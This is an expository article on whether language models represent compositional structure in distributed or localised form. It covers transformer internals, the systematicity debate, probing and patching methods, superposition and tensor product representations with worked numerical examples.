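# Is Compositional Structure in Language Models Distributed or Localised?

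## How a transformer represents text, and what composition means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Most of the sentences it processes in use are new to it, so it needs some way to get from the meanings of words to the meanings of phrases and sentences, which linguists and philosophers call composition. The network represents text as long lists of numbers, with no explicit phrases or sentence diagrams. Researchers disagree about whether the result of composition is spread thinly over the whole network or held in parts that can be found, read and edited.

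Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) survey the evidence in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* and cite experiments by Aljaafari and colleagues as showing that models do not build words and phrases systematically out of smaller pieces, and that the representations are spread over many components and layers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced a model's internal vectors for its input with the output of a short formula over words and their positions, and the model's answers hardly changed. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because a structure can be both orderly and spread over many components.

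### One sentence through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, usually decoder-only ones, in which the computation at each point in a text can use earlier text but not later text. The description below mostly follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "The dog chased the cat." probably becomes six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. Each layer then updates all six vectors. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces 576 activations for these six tokens. In the seven open models that McCoy and colleagues analysed, each activation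 contains between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, and these are the only components that move information from one token to another. For token *i*, a head multiplies the activation *x_j* of each token up to and including *i* by a matrix *W_V*, takes a weighted sum of the results, and multiplies that sum by a second matrix *W_O*:

output at *i* = *W_O* · Σ_j *A_ij* *W_V* *x_j*

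The weights *A_ij* add up to one. To compute them, the head uses two further matrices, one to turn the activation at *i* into a "query" and the other to turn each *x_j* into a "key". A closer match between query and key gives a larger weight. Which token a head draws on is therefore determined separately from what it copies. At "chased", for example, one head might put nearly all its weight on "dog" and copy some information about dogs.

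The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). It applies the same nonlinear function to each token's activation separately, so it moves no information between tokens. Attention has to bring information about "dog" and "chased" into one vector before the feed-forward network can compute something that depends on both.

The attention and MLP parts of each layer add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, so an activation at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added for that token. Later components read from the stream through linear projections, and a single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. The stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.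 There is therefore no strong reason to expect a single coordinate of an activation to mean anything. The activation at "cat" can also include information about other tokens, which Elhage and colleagues note is often the case.

An activation cannot depend on later tokens, which limits where in a sentence the model can represent composed meaning. The activation at "dog" is the same whether the text continues "chased the cat" or "ran away from the cat", so it cannot record that the dog is doing the chasing. The activation at "chased" can record who chased but not whom. The whole sentence is available only at "cat" and then at the full stop. After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's activation into a score for every possible next token.

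Apart from the ban on looking ahead, attention treats the earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so designers have to supply positions separately. The original transformer added a position vector to each embedding. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, uses a method called RoPE that changes only the queries and keys. Position then affects which tokens a head draws on, but no position vector enters the residual stream. McCoy and colleagues point out that any record of position in GPT-OSS's activations is therefore something the model learned to put there.

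### The principle of compositionality

In its standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point, the principle is that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. The logician Richard Montague gave it a mathematical form. Let *F* be a rule of grammar that builds an expression out of parts *e₁* to *e_k*, and let *m* assign meanings. Then for every such rule there must be an operation *G* on meanings such that

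*m*(*F*(*e₁*, …, *e_k*)) = *G*(*m*(*e₁*), …, *m*(*e_k*))

For the rule that joins a noun phrase to a verb phrase, the meaning of "The dog chased the cat" is *G* applied to the meanings of "the dog" and "chased the cat". The meaning of "The cat chased the dog" is *G* applied to the meanings of "the cat" and "chased the dog". The two sentences use the same rules and the same words with the same meanings, but the words are arranged differently, so a different animal is chased. A model that recorded only which words occurred could not distinguish the two sentences.

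The principle can be read in two ways. On the local reading, only the meanings of the immediate parts count, so if "book thieves" and "biblioklepts" mean the same, swapping one for the other never changes what a sentence means. On the weaker, global reading, the internal structure of "book thieves" can still affect the meaning of the sentence. The difference matters for a network because the local reading would let it reduce a phrase to one meaning and discard how that meaning was built. Real languages also have exceptions, such as "kicked the bucket", where knowing "kicked" and "bucket" does not help much. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) takes such cases as a reason to treat compositionality as a matter of degree. It counts a representation as compositional when it can express a great deal but has a short description as a function of symbolic parts.

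A bigger gap is that the principle is about languages and, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) points out, does not settle what would make a speaker or a network compositional.

### Why adding up the words is not enough

Much research on the insides of language models starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write it as

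*x* = *a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + … + *a_mv_m*

where each *v* is a direction that stands for one feature and each *a* gives the feature's strength, which for most features is zero. If the directions are nearly at right angles to one another, the inner product of *x* with *v_i* gives back roughly *a_i*. There may even be more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The hypothesis fits the residual stream well, since the stream is itself a running sum.

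McCoy and colleagues give an example in which a phrase's vector is the sum of its word vectors. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would have the same vector.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it does not have to combine a whole sentence into one sum. But each attention head outputs a weighted sum, which can lose word order. In the first layer of a model like GPT-OSS, what a head copies from a token depends only on which token it is. If a head at the full stop gave equal weight to "dog" and "cat", it would add the same vector to the residual stream whichever word came first.

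Wattenberg and Viégas discuss one remedy, which is to multiply each word's vector by a matrix for its position before adding, giving *Ax* + *By*. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "cat" is (3, 1), *A* leaves a vector unchanged and *B* swaps its two numbers. Plain addition gives (4, 3) whichever animal comes first. With the matrices, dog-then-cat gives (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (2, 5), and cat-then-dog gives (3, 1) + (2, 1) = (5, 2). Attention heads do something loosely similar, because each head has its own matrices. However, a head's matrices pass on only a small part of each vector, and nothing guarantees that the outputs of different heads stay separable. Tensor product representations, a related solution, multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role.

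One could also keep the plain sum and give every pairing of noun and role its own feature, with one direction for dog-as-chaser and an unrelated one for dog-as-chased. This preserves the linear representation hypothesis as stated, but it requires many more features. Ten thousand nouns in twenty roles would need 200,000 separate features, whereas a scheme that combined nouns with roles would need 10,020 vectors. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models give every pairing its own feature. The objection is older than language models, and the number of features is not the most serious problem with this approach.

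### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 many psychologists hoped that neural networks would replace the view of the mind as a system that manipulates symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that they could not. The core of the argument runs like this:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
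2. This is no accident, and it needs an explanation. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so systematic thought requires representations with constituent structure.
3. Nothing about a neural network as such gives its representations constituents. A network can have a node for one of the thoughts and nothing for the other.
4. So either a network lacks what thought requires, or it implements a symbol system. In the latter case the symbol system is the theory of the mind, and the network only describes the machinery underneath.

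They compared the network to someone who learns a language from a phrase book. Such a person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Separate features for each pairing of word and role have the same problem. If "John-agent" and "John-patient" are unrelated atoms, there is no reason to expect a network that has one to have the other.

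Fodor and Pylyshyn required representations to have parts that keep their identity from one thought to the next. A distributed code might or might not have such parts. Their argument does not depend on whether a single unit or a pattern over many units stands for something. They considered both kinds of network and thought the difference mattered little.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is less secure than it looks because symbol systems are systematic only by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that one can write a grammar in which a certain name may appear only in first position. They reply that such a grammar needs an extra rule, whereas a network needs extra work to be systematic at all. The classical explanation therefore rests on simplicity, which still explains systematicity but falls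 short of the near-proof of 1988. The third premise concerns only what the architecture guarantees, not what training might produce. Paul Smolensky, one of the main opponents at the time, accepted that proponents of networks had to explain systematicity, and he devised tensor product representations to do so.

The dispute is still open. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that no network has met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. The two views are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Finding constituents in a trained network answers the objection that networks lack them, but it does not explain why they had to be there, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

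### Behaviour, representation and computation

People often use the word "compositional" for three different claims about a model. The model *behaves compositionally* if it handles new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Its *activations have compositional structure* if they record the parts of an expression and their arrangement. It *computes by composing* if it processes the whole expression by combining its representations of the parts. There are counterexamples to most inferences from one of these claims to another.

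A model can process a language correctly without representing its sentences as built from parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences, made from two names and one relation: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of four entries, none of which has parts, handles this language perfectly. Real test sets are much larger, but models can use shortcuts on them too. One of the best known, SCAN, tests whether a network can turn commands such as "run twice and jump" into actions after it has seen "run" only by itself. Bastings and colleagues, cited by Vegner and colleagues, argue that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it.

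Compositional structure does not guarantee good behaviour either. Vegner and colleagues describe a transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on tasks built by recombining a few hidden variables. Kobayashi's team could decode those variables from the model's activations, yet the model failed on tasks outside the range of its training. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the decoded variables as its input. Poor scores can also come from the test itself. In the COGS test, networks translate sentences into logical formulas. Wu and colleagues changed the format of the formulas but not their meaning, and the same kinds of model did much better on new sentence structures.

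Structure in the activations also doesn't show that the model composed anything. In word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" reportedly lands near "queen". Later work questioned how well this holds, but even if the vectors do have this compositional structure, word2vec is a lookup table that never computes "queen" from anything. If the word were missing from the training text, the table would have no sensible vector for it. McCoy and colleagues use this example to explain how a network could have compositional representations and still generalise badly. They limit their claim accordingly, comparing their work to describing a finished feather rather than studying how feathers grow.

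Theorists of the human mind inferred composition from behaviour. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) sets out their reasoning, which is that composition explains why people generalise as they do. The inference is weaker for a language model because its training text may already have contained the combinations that are supposed to be new. But researchers can inspect a model's activations, which they can't do with a person's thoughts.

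### Probing, patching and ablation

To *probe* a model, a researcher collects activations, labels each with some property, and trains a small classifier or linear map to predict the label. For example, they might take the activation at the full stop in thousands of sentences like "The dog chased the cat." and train a probe to predict the chaser. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in a form that a simple map can extract. This does not show that the model uses the information. Vegner and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that did not help with the model's task, including some that amounted to random noise in the input.

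A probe can detect a real feature but identify a direction that later layers use little. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds to each token a transformed copy of the token before it, so that a concept with direction *v* also appears along a second direction, *Av*. A probe might find *Av* while later layers depend mainly on *v*, and editing the activation along the probe's direction would then do little. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information may be in a form that this kind of probe cannot extract.

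*Patching* directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The dog chased the cat. The animal that ran away was the", where the right continuation is "cat", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it with the animals swapped, so that the right continuation is "dog", but replaces one activation, say the one at the first full stop in layer 20, with the saved one from the same position and layer. If the answer flips to "cat", that activation carries information that affects the answer. But an activation may hold many things about the text so far, and the flip does not show which of them mattered, or whether the chaser and the chased are represented in separable parts of the vector. Strictly, the result also holds only for the sentences tested. If the answer does not flip, the full stop may still have held the information,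 because later positions can also attend directly to "dog", "chased" and "cat".

In *ablation*, the researcher removes a head or a group of neurons by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measures what the model can no longer do. A drop in performance shows that the model relied on the component in that setting, but not that the component did the composing. For example, deleting the embedding of "dog" stops the model from identifying who chased the cat, even though no words have been combined at that point. Some of the drop may also be an artefact, since zero can be a value that the component never normally produces and that later layers never learned to handle. If performance holds up, the component may still matter, because other heads can do the same job or compensate for the loss.

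## What "distributed" and "localised" can mean

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed codes that a group of neurons might use to represent coloured shapes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses his example to argue that people who call a representation distributed may mean either of two quite different things.

Suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours (red, green, blue and white) and four shapes (square, circle, triangle and star). Suppose also that each neuron is either on (1) or off (0). The table shows one example of each kind of code for four of the objects.

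| Object | Local (16 neurons) | Semi-local (8 neurons) | Semi-distributed (6 neurons) | Highly distributed (4 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green square | only neuron 5 on | 0100 1000 | 110 110 | 0101 |
| Red circle | only neuron 2 on | 1000 0100 | 100 100 | 0011 |
| Green circle | only neuron 6 on | 0100 0100 | 110 100 | 1010 |
| Red square | only neuron 1 on | 1000 1000 | 100 110 | 1100 |

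The local code has one neuron for each of the sixteen objects. The semi-local code has four neurons for the colours and four for the shapes, so each object turns on two. The semi-distributed code uses three neurons, A, B and C, for the four colours. Red is A alone, blue is B alone, green is A and B together, and white is C alone. Neurons D, E and F encode the shapes in the same way, and a square is D and E together. The highly distributed code gives each object a different, arbitrary pattern across four neurons, which is enough because four neurons have exactly sixteen patterns.

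A later neuron could multiply each of these values by a weight, sum the results and fire if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a linear readout can select some groups of objects but not others.

| Code | One object | One colour | Green squares and red circles, but not green circles or red squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | yes | yes | yes |
| Semi-local | yes | yes | no |
| Semi-distributed | yes | yes | no |
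| Highly distributed | yes | usually not | depends on the arbitrary patterns |

The semi-local code fails in the last column because the patterns for the green square and the red circle add up to 1100 1100, and so do the patterns for the green circle and the red square. The two pairs therefore have the same combined score under any weights, so no threshold can have both members of one pair above it and both members of the other below it. The same argument rules out a readout for "red" in the highly distributed code above, because the two red patterns and the two green patterns both add up to 1111. The semi-distributed code allows a readout for green, since A + B is 2 for green objects and at most 1 for the others.

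The codes also differ when two objects appear together. The local code turns on two neurons. Oram et al. (2002) point out that with a semi-local code, a red square and a blue triangle turn on four neurons, which don't show which shape is red. In the semi-distributed code, the same two objects turn on A, B, D and E, the same pattern as a single green square.

### Composition and superposition

The four codes are ordered by how many neurons they need, from most to fewest. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) uses a related measure, the fraction of neurons active at any one time. A local code has one active neuron, so *N* neurons can represent only *N* states. A dense code has about half its neurons active and can represent 2^*N* states. Földiák adds that this fraction does not determine what the neurons stand for. A code could assign each item a random handful of neurons, or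 it could have neurons for meaningful features and represent each item with the neurons for its features. Both codes might have the same fraction active, but only the one with meaningful features helps the system handle new items.

Olah builds his account on much the same difference. The semi-local code has separate features for colour and shape and represents an object by combining them, which he calls composition. The highly distributed code has one feature per object, as the local code does, but packs sixteen of these features into four neurons, which he calls superposition. The semi-distributed code combines both approaches, with combinable features that share neurons.

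Composition and superposition compete because both use up activation patterns. If each of *m* neurons is either on or off, there are 2^*m* patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, a code needs 2^*n* patterns to tell the combinations apart, so *n* cannot be larger than *m*. If only one feature can occur at a time, each needs only one pattern, so the neurons can represent 2^*m* features. Four neurons can therefore represent four freely combinable features or sixteen mutually exclusive ones. Olah concludes that it is misleading to credit distributed representations with both generalising to new cases and storing more features than neurons, because the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition.

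In practice, most features are absent most of the time, which lets the strategies coexist. Twenty neurons have 1,048,576 patterns, enough to represent at most 20 features if any combination can occur, 184 if no more than three ever occur together, and 1,447 if no more than two do. These limits only count patterns. A later neuron might not be able to read the features easily, and Olah notes that retrieving items from superposition takes a nonlinear step.

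Activations in a language model are real numbers rather than bits, but directions behave similarly. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles. If any two may overlap slightly, with an inner product of up to δ, it has room for about *e*^(*Cd*δ²) directions, where *C* is a constant. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to language models.

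Small networks learn to use this extra room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of features *x* into fewer numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and rebuild the list as ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A network compressing five features into two numbers kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but kept more, in overlapping directions, when features were rare.

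In one common arrangement, two features point in opposite directions. Say *h* = *x₁* − *x₂*, and the network reads *x₁* as ReLU(*h*) and *x₂* as ReLU(−*h*). If only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly. If *x₁* is 0.8 and *x₂* is 0.5, then *h* is 0.3 and the network gets both wrong, reading 0.3 and 0. But if each feature is present one time in a hundred, independently of the other, this clash happens only one time in ten thousand. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, explains how Elhage and colleagues measure such crowding. If *w_i* is the direction of feature *i*, and *ŵ_i* is the same direction scaled to length one, the feature takes up

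*d_i* = ‖*w_i*‖² / Σ_j (*ŵ_i* · *w_j*)²

dimensions. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and each of two opposite features scores ½. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

Olah's terms "superposition" and "composition" both have other uses. Researchers who study language models usually use "superposition" in Olah's stricter sense, to mean that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses Smolensky's definition, by which a code is superpositional if the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and B. A code can meet that definition without having more features than dimensions. For the philosopher Tim van Gelder, whose view LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes, a code is superposed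 if the same units help to represent different items. By that standard even the semi-local code is superposed, because its green neuron helps to represent all four green objects. Olah's "composition" is weaker than the composition of sentences. Turning on features for dog, cat and chasing does not record who chased whom, and Wattenberg and Viégas warn that a search for meaningful features may miss such relations.

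A code can also look distributed in a third, trivial way. If two neurons represent red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), rotating the code by 45 degrees moves red to (0.71, 0.71) and green to (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both colours, but the two directions are still at right angles, and a readout with rotated weights works exactly as before. Olah sets this case aside because the geometry is the same, but it matters for language models because the residual stream has no preferred axes. The neurons inside a feed-forward network do form preferred axes. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating them would change the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis.

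### Neurons, directions, tokens, layers and components

In *Local versus distributed*, Spratling (2005) calls the two terms a poor description of neural codes. They are more useful when a claim also specifies whether it is about neurons, directions, token positions, layers, or components such as attention heads. The same representation can be localised at one of these levels and distributed at another, and the answer can even depend on the scale considered within a single level. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) considered a network that stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions. One group of units represents the agent and another represents the patient. "Chimpanzee" is a pattern over the whole agent group, and "gorilla" would be a different pattern over the same units. The role is therefore localised to a group of units, while the filler is distributed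 across that group. They described such codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

Any proposed set of parts can be tested in two ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures *faithfulness* by leaving the set intact and fixing everything else of the same kind at its average value. A score of 1 means that the model performs as well as it does with nothing fixed. The paper measures *completeness* by fixing the set itself at its average. A score of 0 means that the model performs no better than it does with everything fixed. A small set that passes both tests is good evidence that the behaviour is localised. If faithfulness rises only slowly as the set grows, or if the model still performs well without the set, the behaviour is spread across more parts.

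For *neurons*, Arora and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". A set of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuit size depends heavily on the choice of axes. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, circuits built from feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the feed-forward networks' outputs, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. The sentences in each test also followed one template, so the average values probably still contained the structure of the sentence, and the 200 neurons had only to supply whether the subject was singular or plural.

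If performance declines gradually whichever neurons a researcher removes, that is evidence against localisation in neurons. A neuron that responds to just one item is only weak evidence for localisation. Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith (2011), in *Neural representations of compositional structures*, simulated a neuron that fired only for "triangle" when they tested shapes, but also fired for "colour" when they tested categories. In another simulation, they used 5,000 neurons to represent a vector of 100 numbers, then destroyed the neurons one by one, starting with those most specific to the item. Accuracy did not fall significantly until half the neurons were gone.

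For *directions*, a researcher can take two sentences and swap only the part of the activation that lies in a small subspace. If the output changes as much as it would after swapping the whole activation, and the same subspace works for new sentences, the information is localised there. If getting the same effect takes a large share of the dimensions, or a new subspace for each kind of sentence, the information is not localised. The subspace may need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and use the circle to compute which day is two days after Monday. Even a simple grammatical property may be encoded in different directions for different kinds of words. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that BERT, an earlier language model, encodes number for nouns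 and number for verbs in directions at right angles to each other.

If information is localised at a *token position*, patching that position should flip the model's answer, and patching all the others should leave it unchanged. If patching each of several positions shifts the answer a little, the information is spread across them. The result can also depend on the layer, because information moves between positions. In BERT, the subject's grammatical number reaches the position where the model needs it through intermediate tokens rather than directly.

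For *layers*, a sharp change in the effect of patching from one layer to the next is evidence for localisation, and a gradual change over many layers is evidence against it. Probes are a poor guide here because the residual stream carries information forward, so something a model computes in layer 10 may still be readable in layer 30 even if the layers between don't use it.

For *components*, the localised picture predicts that a few attention heads or feed-forward networks are enough for the behaviour, and that the model fails without them. Small contributions from many heads, or different heads for different sentences, would count against it. A selective failure after damage is weaker evidence for localisation than it seems, and psychologists have argued over similar evidence from brain injuries. According to LibreTexts, Martha Farah damaged artificial networks and produced selective deficits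 like those others had taken as signs of localised functions. She argued that because the networks were distributed, such deficits could not show that a function was localised. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied that she had assumed the networks were distributed without checking. They damaged each of the 16 hidden units in their own network, and found that damage to the most local units caused the most severe and specific deficits. To interpret a deficit, a researcher therefore also needs to know what the damaged part was doing.

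### Hard cases

Suppose a model encodes who did the chasing along a single direction that gives equal weight to all 4,096 coordinates of an activation. This information is distributed over coordinates but localised in a one-dimensional subspace. Deleting one coordinate weakens the signal by about 0.02 per cent, whereas deleting the direction removes it. Both descriptions are correct, but the one-dimensional description is more informative in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status.

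Olah's example of a probe for "red" on the local code is a harder case. A probe with a positive weight on each of the four neurons for red objects will be right every time, even though the code has no feature for red, just four unrelated neurons that a person would group together. Three further tests would reveal that the feature is missing.

One test is to leave a combination, such as red stars, out of the probe's training data. On the local code, the probe then never learns a weight for the red-star neuron, so it fails on red stars. On the semi-local code it would succeed, because red stars turn on the same red neuron as red squares. Another test is a control task, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as training the probe on random labels. With the local code, a linear probe can learn any labelling of the sixteen objects,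 so its success with "red" means little. With the semi-local code, it can learn only about one labelling in ten. The last test is to edit the code. In the semi-local code, turning off "green" and turning on "red" changes a green square into a red square. In the local code, adding the probe's "red" direction to a green square turns on all four red objects.

Information can be present in many places but used in only one. It is *present* in an activation if a probe can extract it, and *used* there if changing it changes what the model does. In Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe on the full activation could tell two kinds of task apart at every layer, partly because the prompts used different words. The probe alone would suggest that the information was distributed across all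 the layers, but an intervention along one direction had its largest effect at layer 5, which suggests that the model used the information mainly there.

A model can contain information without using it, even in its final layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave the wrong answer, and trained a probe on its final layer to predict the right one. In one condition the probe was correct 74 per cent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

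The reverse mismatch can also occur. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching the object tokens in middle layers changed the model's count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same tokens, but patching them had no effect. The paper suggests that attention had by then stopped moving the count to the token that produces the answer.

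Even when a probe finds a direction that affects a model's output, some of the features along that direction may have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down what a truth probe reads in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. Only about 12 per cent of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe favoured and 1 per cent for random ones. When they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller: removing shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 9 per cent.

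Models do sometimes use the information that a probe can extract from them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* reports that removing information about grammatical number from BERT reduced how much of it a probe could extract and also made the model's predictions worse, and that the two effects corresponded well.

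## Binding words to roles inside one vector

Grammatical number is a single property of a word, so one direction can be enough to encode it. Who chased whom is harder to encode, because the same word must be represented differently depending on its role. Smolensky's tensor product representations (1990) are a general solution. Two papers from August 2026 examine whether language models learn this solution without having it built in.

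### Tensor product representations

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each paired with a role, such as subject. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* multiplies each number in *f* by each number in *r* and puts the results in a grid, with one row for each number in *f*. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure:

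*T* = *f₁* ⊗ *r₁* + *f₂* ⊗ *r₂* + … + *f_n* ⊗ *r_n*

Suppose dog = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). The calculation omits the verb because it is the same in all the examples below.

- dog ⊗ subject = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]
- cat ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [1, −1]]
- "Dog chases cat" = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Reading a word back out, which Smolensky called unbinding, takes one multiplication. The unbinding vector for the subject is (½, ½), because its inner product with the subject vector is 1 and its inner product with the object vector is 0. Multiplying the grid by it gives 1·½ + 1·½ = 1 for the top row and 1·½ − 1·½ = 0 for the bottom row. The result, (1, 0), is the vector for dog. The unbinding vector for the object, (½, −½), gives (0, 1), the vector for cat. "Cat chases dog" has a different grid, [[1, −1], [1, 1]], so this code distinguishes the two sentences, which simply adding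 the word vectors does not.

If *u_j* has an inner product of 1 with role *j* and 0 with every other role, then *T* *u_j* = *f_j*. Such vectors exist whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires the role vectors to have at least as many dimensions as there are roles. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is approximate but can still be accurate.

Changing the subject to cat gives "Cat chases cat", which is [[0, 0], [2, 0]]. All four numbers differ from those for "Dog chases cat", although only one word has changed, so no single number stores the subject. But the same two unbinding vectors recover the subject and the object exactly. If the matrix is written as a list of four numbers, any subject contributes a vector of the form (*a*, *a*, *b*, *b*), and any object contributes one of the form (*a*, −*a*, *b*, −*b*). The code is therefore distributed over the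 coordinates, but each role is localised in its own two-dimensional subspace, at right angles to the other.

The grids grow quickly. Filler vectors of 100 numbers and role vectors of 50 give 5,000 numbers, more than the 2,880 in an activation of GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues therefore look for a slightly looser code, in which a matrix *W* turns the grid into a vector of the right size:

*h* = *W*(*f₁* ⊗ *r₁* + … + *f_n* ⊗ *r_n*) + *b*

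The matrix can rotate, stretch or compress the original code. Each pair still contributes separately to the sum, although compression can make unbinding inexact.

### Matrix binding and echo features

The *Ax* + *By* scheme, known as additive matrix binding, is a special case of this one. If the two role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tensor product grid is *x* and *y* side by side, and setting *W* to *A* and *B* side by side gives *Ax* + *By*. McCoy and colleagues note that the other major schemes for coding symbols in vectors are special cases too. A good fit therefore supports the whole family of schemes but does not show which one a network uses.

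Wattenberg and Viégas consider analysing such a code with tools that look for single directions. Suppose that an activation has the form *x* + *Ay*, where *x* and *y* are each sums of a few features from a stock of *m*. A sparse autoencoder trained on many such activations will probably find 2*m* features, with one direction, *v*, for each concept in the first position and another, *Av*, for the same concept in the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. In the worked example, the echoes of "dog" are (1, 1, 0, 0) for the subject and (1, −1, 0, 0) for the object. They are at right angles, so comparing them does not reveal that both represent "dog". A list of three items would produce three echoes of each concept, and a tree could produce more.

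The argument assumes random matrices and sparse, independent features, and Wattenberg and Viégas call it conjectural. As a test, they suggest looking for a single linear map that pairs off many apparently redundant features, which would be strong evidence for echoes. Without such a test, a catalogue with one feature for dog-as-subject and another for dog-as-object is ambiguous. The network might combine a common "dog" vector with a role, or it might have learned two unrelated features, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book objection.

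### Replacing a small network's activations with a formula

McCoy and colleagues look for tensor product structure in a trained network's activations with their method, DISCOVER. They keep the network's weights fixed, collect its activations for many inputs, and fit the formula above to them, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* to minimise the squared error. They then feed the formula's output to the rest of the network in place of the real activations. They measure approximation accuracy, the share of new inputs for which the network still produces the whole output correctly.

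The researchers have to choose the roles before fitting the formula. For lists of up to six letters, they compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M, Z and C | Number of roles in all |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first, second, third, fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last, third from last, second from last, last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | both of the above combined | 21 |
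| Wickelroles | the letters on either side | 729 |
| Bag-of-words | the same role for every letter | 1 |

A good fit is not guaranteed, because the formula places strict constraints on the vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ. Most ways of assigning vectors to lists would violate such constraints.

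The first tests used small networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to copy a list, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends. They used four architectures, training ten copies of each per task. One was a transformer that had to compress the whole list into a single vector, since an ordinary transformer has a vector for each letter and little need to bind letters to roles. With bidirectional roles, average approximation accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task, and 0.973 in the other.

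Left-to-right roles fitted badly in a recurrent network trained to reverse lists, while right-to-left roles did nearly as well as bidirectional ones. Wickelroles always did worse than bidirectional roles despite having 35 times as many roles to adjust, so flexibility alone does not explain the good fits. Bag-of-words roles failed on all three tasks, but fitted fairly well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The networks seem to have encoded order mainly when the task required it.

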